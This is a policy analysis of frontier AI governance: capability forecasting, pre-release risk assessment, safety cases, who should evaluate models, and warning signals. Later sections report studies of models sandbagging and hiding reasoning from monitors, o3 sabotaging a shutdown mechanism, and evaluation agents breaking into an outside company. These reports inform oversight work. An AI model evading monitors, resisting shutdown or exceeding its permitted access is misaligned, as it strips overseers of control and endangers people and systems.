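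Their caution is reasonable, but readers could easily misunderstand it. As Willis and colleagues explain, low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability. Yet in their table of possible measures, they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because it is so uncertain how a disaster might happen. This goes too far for at least some dangers. Hospitals would respond to an epidemic in much the same way whether or not its creator had used an AI model, and the table lists plenty of response measures for pandemics.

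The assessment also doesn't show that the forecasts the EU asks for are impossible. Willis and colleagues declined to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, whereas the code calls for companies to estimate when their own models will reach a measurable level of capability. Companies know their training plans and can check their estimates within a few years.

National risk registers tend to handle AI less precisely than other dangers. The UK's National Risk Register scores acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, for likelihood and impact in a reasonable worst-case scenario. The 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that weakens society more gradually, and chronic risks do not get these scores. The government published a separate analysis of chronic risks in 2025. Listing AI can prompt officials to think about it, but without a date or a probability they can't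 tell whether to prepare this year or in ten years. The register could keep AI as a chronic risk and still score a few acute events, such as an AI-assisted attack on the water supply.

International bodies have mainly summarised research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared for governments by a large group of independent experts, concludes that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply. A minister can infer from this that all three possibilities need preparation, but not how much to spend on each. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and a mandate to produce an annual summary of the evidence that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel could usefully include dated forecasts and report the following year on how they turned out, though its mandate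 does not require this.

Governments also need people who can judge a company's forecast. When the code came out in 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. Without such a unit, the Office could receive an estimate that a dangerous model was four months away and have no way to tell whether that was too early, too late or about right.

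### How accurate the forecasts have been

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, found that its panel expected AI to score 14% on a hard coding benchmark for 2026, yet one model had scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the model's score was more than double the forecast, so the new set would have to be much harder for the forecast to be accurate.

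Estimates of how quickly task length doubles vary widely, even when they use the same measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for models released since 2024, but 131 days if the data start in 2023 and about 196 days if they start in 2019. METR's original 2025 estimate was about seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimates 4.2 months when a model must succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The table applies these rates to the company that needs to know when its models will go from one-hour to eight-hour cyber challenges.

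| Data | Doubling time | Time from one hour to eight |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | About 9 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | About 13 months |
| AI Security Institute, 80% success | 4.2 months | About 13 months |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | About 19 months |

None of these rates is obviously right. The recent data may reflect a lasting acceleration or a short burst based on a few models. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, so the rate for cyberattacks could be different. Errors in the starting point affect the forecast less than errors in the rate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays the forecast date by about a third of a doubling time, or one month at the fastest rate in the table.

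Existing tests are becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, nobody can tell how much harder the tasks would have to be for it to fail. Forecasters may therefore lose their best data series just as models approach the capabilities that worry them most. Fulfilling a duty to forecast will require funding for longer and harder tests.

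Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, described AI taking over much of AI research within about two years. It forecast that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best models scored about 75% that August. When the scenario's creators graded their predictions in early 2026, they found that progress on quantifiable measures had been about 65% as fast as forecast. At that pace, a development forecast to take a year would take about a year and a half.

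A regulator can't correct for these errors by moving every date earlier, because *AI 2027* and the expert panel were wrong in opposite directions. But a scenario that runs 50% late can still be more useful than no scenario, especially if it prompts a government to start work that takes years. The error was detectable only because the scenario included numbers and dates.

### Why the duty should be one of method

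The law could require companies to make accurate forecasts or to follow a proper process in making them. A duty of accuracy would make little sense for a single probability. If a company gives a 10% chance that its next model will pass a threshold, and the model passes, the company may still have forecast carefully, because outcomes correctly given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

Judging a series of forecasts is fairer than judging a single one, but it takes a long time. Suppose companies follow METR's format and are perfectly calibrated, so that each threshold has an 80% chance of being passed between its 10% and 90% dates. A regulator that fined any company for missing at least two of five independent forecasts would still fine about 26% of these companies, and it might wait a decade to do so because companies rarely pass dangerous thresholds.

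Penalties for inaccuracy would also make forecasts worse. A company could protect itself by giving a range so wide that it could hardly miss, such as "between one month and ten years". It could also influence the outcome, for example by delaying a test until after the date it had given.

A duty of method would require the company to:

- define the capability so that others can tell whether a model has it
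- attach probabilities to dates, including an early date that it thinks unlikely
- list its main assumptions, such as how much computation it plans to use
- update the forecast when those assumptions change, and keep the old versions
- score its past forecasts and explain large or repeated errors

The EU's code already covers much of this. It requires companies to state their justifications and assumptions and to log changes to their safety policies. It recognises that information about future developments may change, which would make it hard to treat an honest mistake as a breach. When setting their margin for error, companies must consider uncertainties such as the past accuracy of similar assessments. But the code lets a company give a range of dates without probabilities, and it does not require the company to publish a score. The AI Office could ask for probabilities and published scores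 in guidance. Anthropic's policy is a partial precedent, because the company promises to grade its progress openly against public safety goals, though these goals are not forecasts.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event occurred, a company that had given it a 20% chance would score 0.64 and one that had given it an 80% chance would score 0.04, so lower scores are better. Companies could build a record faster by also forecasting minor results, such as their next model's score on a standard virology test. These results would arrive every few months, and a company that consistently underestimated them would probably be underestimating dangerous capabilities too.

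The best objection to a duty of method is that a company could follow every step and still produce a useless forecast. Regulators therefore need some control over quality, starting with honesty. A company that tells investors to expect a breakthrough by summer, but tells the AI Office that the same capability is three years away, should have to explain the difference. If its internal plans show that it never believed the official forecast, that should count as a breach even if the forecast turns out to be correct. A company should also be at fault if it ignores its own scaling results. In both cases the regulator would judge the company on what it knew at the time, as is normal in due diligence.

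### Whether published forecasts speed up competition

Forecasting a danger may help bring it about. If one developer announces that it expects to automate most AI research within a year, its rivals may cut their testing to keep up, and governments may decide that slowing their own companies down is too risky. Terrorists could also learn from forecasts which company's models to watch for help with biological weapons.

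Competition puts pressure on safety decisions. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because it feared that, if it stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Some safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer wants to go further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A developer could use a forecast that a rival is about to pass a threshold as an excuse to invoke such a clause early.

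But developers already talk publicly about the benefits their next models will bring, because it attracts customers and investors. A duty to forecast would require them to also estimate when dangerous capabilities might arrive. The risk of a race is a good reason to limit who sees the details, but not to skip the forecast. A company could give the regulator its full estimate and publish only the method, the broad range and, later, how accurate the forecast was. Health and security agencies could receive the parts they need to prepare.

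Pooling the forecasts, as the companies in the EU taskforce discussed, would make it harder to see which company is ahead. It could also hide the danger if the regulator published only an average. Suppose three companies expect to pass the same threshold in 6, 18 and 30 months. The average is 18 months, but the public would face the first such model in about six. A pooled forecast should estimate when the first company will pass the threshold, and a country given only the average should ask for the earliest forecast.

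## Assessing a model's risks before it is used or released

The virus company can use a forecast to estimate when to expect a dangerous model, but once the model exists, the company has to find out how dangerous it is. A risk assessment is the process of identifying how a given system could cause harm, estimating the likelihood and severity of that harm, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Testing what the model can do is only part of this process, because a capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download.

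Current practice owes much to *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at other developers, universities and non-profits. The paper proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could materially help cause a catastrophe, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. It called for developers to use the results in decisions about training, release, security and what to tell outsiders.

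### From a harm scenario to a threshold

An assessment starts with an account of how the harm would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides such accounts into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The developer then fills in the steps between them. The virus company would have to describe who the attacker is, what they already know and which steps they couldn't carry out alone.

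Those difficult steps determine what to test. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that novices struggle most with practical laboratory skills, including the unwritten knowledge researchers gain through lab work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, explains that the company therefore gives its models descriptions of failed experiments and asks what went wrong. If the real obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials, a high score on these tests is less alarming than it looks.

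Next, the developer sets capability thresholds. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human. According to The Decoder, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

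No single test measures whether a novice could make a weapon, so OpenAI uses substitute tests, each with its own threshold. The thresholds for the High level come from experts' scores on the same questions.

| Test | Expert mark | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
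| Unwritten knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four marks in the last column, and OpenAI treated it as High to be cautious. OpenAI had to use its judgement because the definition of High doesn't specify how many tests a model has to pass. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative.

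### Drawing out the model's best performance

The last two columns differ because Astra has learned to refuse some dangerous requests. An attacker may find a way around the refusals, so testers want to know what the model could do if it did not refuse. Astra passes or fails the test of unwritten knowledge depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. Counting every refusal as a success probably overstates the model's ability. Developers can instead test a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer everything, as OpenAI did for its newer tests of Critical biological capability. Astra did not reach the mark on any of them.

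Testers also need to give the model good tools and enough time. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

A model that fails a task in testing may still be able to do it, because a user may later have better instructions, better tools or more time than the testers had. A success does prove that the model can do the task, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

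Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. They may also be able to underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, whereas it caught nearly all of those made by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was instructed to underperform, the experiment doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to hide deliberate underperformance.

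### Whether people do better with a model's help

A model can answer questions about laboratory work better than most experts and still be of little help to a beginner doing that work. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. Seventy-seven could use AI models, and the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

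Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have reduced a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them.

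The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't support much more than that. So few people finished the workflow that even if AI truly doubled the completion rate, fewer than a third of trials this size would find a statistically significant effect. The models are also more than a year old, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps someone with a biology degree, who may be the more worrying attacker.

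The virus company's trial has different weaknesses. Its participants had some laboratory training but only wrote plans. A clear advantage in planning would justify running a laboratory trial with a harmless substitute for the virus and adopting safeguards until the results came in.

### From capability to risk

A risk assessment has to estimate how often people would use a model to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, but developers often assess only what the model can do. The risk can depend heavily on facts that no test of the model can supply. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That is 0.02 expected successes a year. A new model prompts another 20 people to try and makes everyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which raises the figure to 0.056. A laboratory trial could estimate the increase in each person's chance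 of success, but the doubling in attempts matters more, and an intelligence agency would know more about that than the developer would.

If each success killed 10,000 people on average, the model would add 360 expected deaths a year (0.036 × 10,000). Safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would leave 36. A company that had promised to stay below ten would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. The figures would be very rough, but writing them down lets a critic see which ones the decision depends on.

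Estimating the effect of safeguards is also difficult. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent a safeguarded version of Astra requests that it should refuse, and it refused 82.9% of them. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would get at least one answer about 61% of the time. OpenAI responds that an attacker needs tailored help at many stages, so a single answer is not enough, and that repeated attempts may lead to a ban. This is plausible for a novice making a virus, but less reassuring for cyberattacks, where one working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) can do a lot of damage.

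The developer then compares the remaining risk with its stated limit and records the decision. Under OpenAI's policy, as updated in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A good record would include the assumptions, the tests that failed and any dissent. In the virus case, it should contain the arguments of the biologists who thought the plans would not have worked, because a later trial may show they were right.

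### Frontier safety policies and safety cases

Companies use frontier safety policies to settle some of these choices before they have a finished model to sell. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the new laws, traces the idea partly to a proposal by METR. OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The current version tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

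Fixing the threshold early makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. But a policy can be precise about capabilities and still be vague about what should follow. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's test for releasing Astra was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two honest people could disagree about whether the same evidence meets that test.

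The company can also change the policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. New evidence is a good reason to revise a policy. But a company that changes its policy while assessing a model should publish the result under both versions, so that outsiders can tell whether the model passed because it was safer or because the standard had changed.

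A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. If an AI company wanted to give its model to hospitals, its main claim might be that doing so would not materially help anyone make a virus. It would support this with narrower claims, for example that only vetted staff can log in, that filters block requests about dangerous pathogens, and that nobody can steal the weights. Each of these would need its own evidence.

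*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer could make for a model's safety. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. If that is no longer true, the developer can argue that its controls would prevent the harm, or that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm.

Under a threshold test, a developer may go ahead unless the tests reveal a danger. A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for thinking the model is safe, which matters because a test that finds no danger is only weak evidence of safety. But the developer writes the safety case, and it can be persuasive while leaving out a scenario nobody thought of. There is also no agreement on how much evidence is enough. It would therefore be excessive to demand a full safety case for every model, but reasonable to demand one once a model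 crosses a danger threshold, or if the developer can't rule out that it has.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026. Under its policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (Hardened systems have strong protection against attack.) A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

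On 7 August the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion to the previous night, after several days of evaluations. Without waiting for certainty, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored all of the model's work as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it.

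OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives part of the evidence, and the system card gives more. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks. OpenAI did not rely on that score, because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

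The most persuasive evidence came from tests on real targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and took full control of the system within 12 hours.

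Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's decision was right, even though one browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. The company's experts had shown in a few days that the model could do the difficult part of the task, and nothing suggested that those two targets were unusually weak. Worryingly, another company could have used the same wording and evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. A threshold that specified the number and type of targets would make that harder.

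OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, planning to give vetted defenders access later. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems when they could not solve their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

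OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses. Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. The monitor for unauthorised actions runs at the same time as the model, so it may not stop a harmful action before it happens. OpenAI judged these risks acceptable without publishing a numerical limit, so outsiders can examine its reasons but cannot check whether it met a standard.

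### What tests of a model leave out

Astra's assessment relied on specialised tests. General-purpose benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to advertise their models, would have revealed very little. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice lists as relevant to systemic risk. They used an AI model to classify the questions, after checking its classifications of 597 of them against those of human experts.

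Of the benchmark questions Prandi and colleagues counted, only 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. More than 100,000 concerned the tendency to make things up, but that figure overstates how much the benchmarks test this tendency, because it includes ordinary factual questions, which a model may get wrong only because it doesn't know the answer.

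The study shows that a company can't meet its European duties by pointing to high scores on popular benchmarks. It doesn't show that developers neglect these dangers. It left out coding tests, and its survey of industry practice found that OpenAI and Anthropic use specialised tests from SecureBio, which were not among the six it examined. Seventeen well-designed questions can also be more informative than thousands of easy ones.

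Even better tests of the model would miss dangers that come from the organisation around it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use hazard analysis to find such dangers. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Analysts map who controls what, what orders each controller can give and what information comes back. Then they work out which orders would be dangerous to give, omit or delay, and how each of these failures could happen. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, emphasise that harm can occur even when every component works as intended.

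A company might let an AI agent edit its code and use a monitor that reports suspicious changes within 30 minutes. The agent could make hundreds of changes in that time, so the monitor may work as specified and still be too slow to prevent the damage. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a fictional developer that they pieced together from companies' public documents and the law. They found that the documents described technical controls fairly well but often did not identify who was responsible for important decisions. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it. They also did not make clear who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. Carlucci and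 colleagues acknowledge that real companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't check.

Carlucci and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet calculate the probability of losing control of an AI system. Analysts of cyberattacks have decades of data and a standard way to divide an attack into steps, but analysts of loss of control have neither. Hazard analysis doesn't need a probability, but that also means a company can't use it to check whether a risk is below its limit. Different analysts may also identify different hazards from the same facts.

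A developer of a Critical model should use both approaches, because each depends on the other. For example, Carlucci and colleagues' list of hazards includes a mismatch between a company's safeguards and what its model can do, which only capability tests can detect. For a small firm making a minor change to an existing model, a short review of who can stop the system, and how quickly, may be enough.

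### When assessment falls due

Statutes mostly tie assessment to release, but before then employees can misuse a model and thieves can steal it. A sensible rule is to assess the relevant risks before each step that exposes more people or systems to the model.

Before training, the developer has no model to test, but it can forecast what the model may be able to do, decide how to protect the weights, and choose points during training at which to run inexpensive tests. Those tests matter because a duty that applies during development is of limited use if the developer discovers only near the end that it applied. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but the company did not conclude that Astra might be one until the model was already in internal use. Some of that work then had to stop because it fell short of the new requirements.

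Dangerous tests also need their own risk assessment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Before asking a model to attack something, the developer should check that the model can't reach anything outside the test. This check comes before the capability assessment, so the developer has to assume the model may be more capable than expected.

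OpenAI now restricts internal access to models like Astra at first, and requires them to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use them widely as coding agents. That is a sensible minimum for any developer whose model can change the developer's own systems. Developers can leave full trials with human participants until just before public release, unless the early tests raise concerns.

A developer's duty to assess a model continues after release, because the model's risks change with the tools and permissions that people give it. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit under ordinary access, but 92% under "Daybreak Blue", the access level for vetted defenders. A developer can't learn much about the risks at one level by assessing the model at the other. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on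 Astra. A developer should reassess a model whenever it makes a change of this size, even if the weights stay the same.

### Who should do the assessing

A developer's own staff usually have the best access. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards. They found new ways to get forbidden help with exploits, and the company then addressed them. Four private firms tested the safeguards from outside, with some extra access, and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. Access may not explain the whole difference, because the internal search also used a great deal of computing power, but an outsider's failure to find a weakness does not prove that none exists.

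A developer's own staff are the least independent assessors, because their employer profits from the release and managers can reorganise their teams. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute, which is a weakness of self-assessment.

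Government institutes have no stake in a company's sales, but they may not get enough time or information. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and at controlling the reasoning it did write out. Both abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but the institute ran out of time to test whether it could do so while working as an agent. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

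| Assessor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Usually the fullest | Know the model well; may lack knowledge of weapons or likely attackers | Weak, because their employer profits from release |
| Paid auditor or testing firm | Whatever the contract allows | Often strong in one specialism | Limited if the firm needs repeat business or permission to publish |
| Embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) | Potentially close to that of staff | Can learn the company's systems over months | Depends on who pays them, who can remove them and whom they may tell |
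| Government institute | Depends on the law or the company's goodwill | Can draw on classified information, but competes with industry for experts | No commercial stake, though a government may favour its own companies |

No assessor is best in every respect, so a duty to assess should involve more than one. The developer should still do most of the testing. For models that may have crossed a dangerous threshold, outside assessors should check the developer's work before release, with a guaranteed minimum of time and access. Lawmakers could go further than the Illinois rule on auditors' fees by having a regulator choose the outside assessor and pay it from a levy on developers, so that assessors do not lose future contracts for reporting unfavorable findings.

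An evaluator embedded at the virus company would have seen the trial result as soon as the testers did, and could have asked why several hundred people still had access. But this would have made little difference if the company could forbid the evaluator to tell anyone else.

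## Choosing warning signals and when to raise the alarm

An evaluator who is free to speak still has to decide which results justify an alarm. Waiting for proof may leave no time to act, but if the evaluator reports every odd result, people will soon stop listening.

### What counts as a warning signal

A warning signal is evidence, available before any serious harm, that a catastrophe is more likely than people had assumed. It differs from a capability threshold being crossed, and from an incident, where something has already gone wrong. In the virus case, the trial result is a signal. The company would record a threshold crossing if it concluded that the model met the company's definition of dangerous, and an incident if a customer used the model to try to make a virus.

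An event can be both an incident and a signal, like the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggested what more capable agents might do. Signals are easy to neglect because laws and safety policies mostly impose duties when an incident happens or a threshold is crossed, so a worrying result just short of a threshold may not require anyone to act.

Intelligence analysts write down in advance which warning signs they will look for, so that they don't neglect them. American analysts developed the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply it to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They define an "indicator" as a behaviour that would suggest danger, and an "indication" as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. A developer that has published its indicators will find it harder to dismiss an awkward result as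 irrelevant.

SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from a conference on AI in Singapore, also recommends choosing warning signs early. Its candidates include computing power, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, expert testimony, cyberattacks, job losses and lawsuits. Lawsuits are one of the weaker candidates because they usually follow harm, so they would give little early warning of a catastrophe.

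### Yellow lines and red lines

The simplest signal is a capability score close to a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to set an "alert threshold", which flags when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next tests. The evaluation gave this developer only 50% for its risk monitoring system and recommended that it track other signs as well as capabilities.

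The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use two levels in their voluntary framework of July 2025. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. As Zhang and colleagues describe the framework, a developer whose model approaches a yellow line adds protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on the model's development or release. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed the yellow line, with basic testing for models below it and more rigorous checks for those beyond it.

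One of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The virus company could treat a clear advantage in planning as its yellow line, and success in the laboratory with a harmless substitute as its red line. It could then respond to its inconclusive trial, such as by restricting staff access and running a larger trial, without having to decide that the model was dangerous.

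This is better than a single threshold, which encourages a company to treat every result below it as reassuring. But a yellow line is useful only if it is far enough below the red line to leave time for a response. *Towards AI-45° Law* calls for scientific consensus on where to draw these lines, but no such consensus exists for most dangers.

### Behaviour that departs from instructions

Capability scores don't show whether a model will do as its users ask. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators of a coming loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Clearer instructions reduced the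 sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also sort the evidence into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, control has failed and the harm is widespread.

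They decline to say which level the world has reached, and the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard that would be. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they attacked a real company, which suggests at least Level 2. Anyone who counts the intrusion as measurable harm could argue for Level 4. A government that tied its response to these levels would need a rule for mixed cases. It should also act well before Level 4, because dangerous systems may be in wide use by then, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn.

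### A score built from 13 indicators

A list of worrying behaviours doesn't show how worried to be when a model displays some of them and not others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to combine them into one score. They borrow from theories of crime, which explain harmful acts by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. Their 13 indicators fall into three groups:

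- misaligned motive: curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy
- harmful capability: autonomy, cyberattack skills, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- evasion of monitoring: awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, and sabotage

The researchers measured motive, capability and evasion with 29 tasks, averaged the results for each, and multiplied the three averages. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12. Because the averages are multiplied, a model scores high only if all three conditions are present. If better training cut the same model's motive score to 0.1, its total would fall to 0.03, even though it was as capable as before.

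Thirteen models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues tested whether these scores predicted failures by running the models through 400 simulated cases in 20 scenarios, such as shutting down a competing program to free up memory. They counted a case as a failure only if the model completed the harmful act and another AI model monitoring it did not detect this. Models with higher scores tended to fail more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios as well as models.

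These are promising results for fairly cheap tests. The score also picked up differences that capability alone would have missed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to its greater tendency to evade monitoring. However, with only 13 models, a standard calculation puts the plausible range for the 0.84 correlation at roughly 0.54 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.57 means the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in failures.

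The simulations also differ greatly from a real loss of control, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In one published example, the model was instructed to hide a copy of some attack software before deleting the original. A model that complies may be too obedient to bad instructions, which is a real danger but a different one from pursuing its own aims. The models scored an average of 0.71 for awareness of their situation, so some may have behaved better in the 29 tasks because they recognised that they were being tested.

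For now, the score is more useful for ranking models than for triggering an alarm, because nobody knows whether 0.17 is safe or 0.3 would be dangerous. A regulator could still use a high score, or a sudden rise from one model to the next, as a reason to look more closely.

### Signs of misuse and traces in public

Once people are using a model, the developer can watch for signs of misuse. A user may keep rewording a refused question about a pathogen, or several accounts may each ask for one harmless-looking part of the same attack. These patterns are some evidence of intent, which capability tests cannot provide. But most people who ask about pathogens are students, doctors or researchers, and monitoring them intrudes on their privacy.

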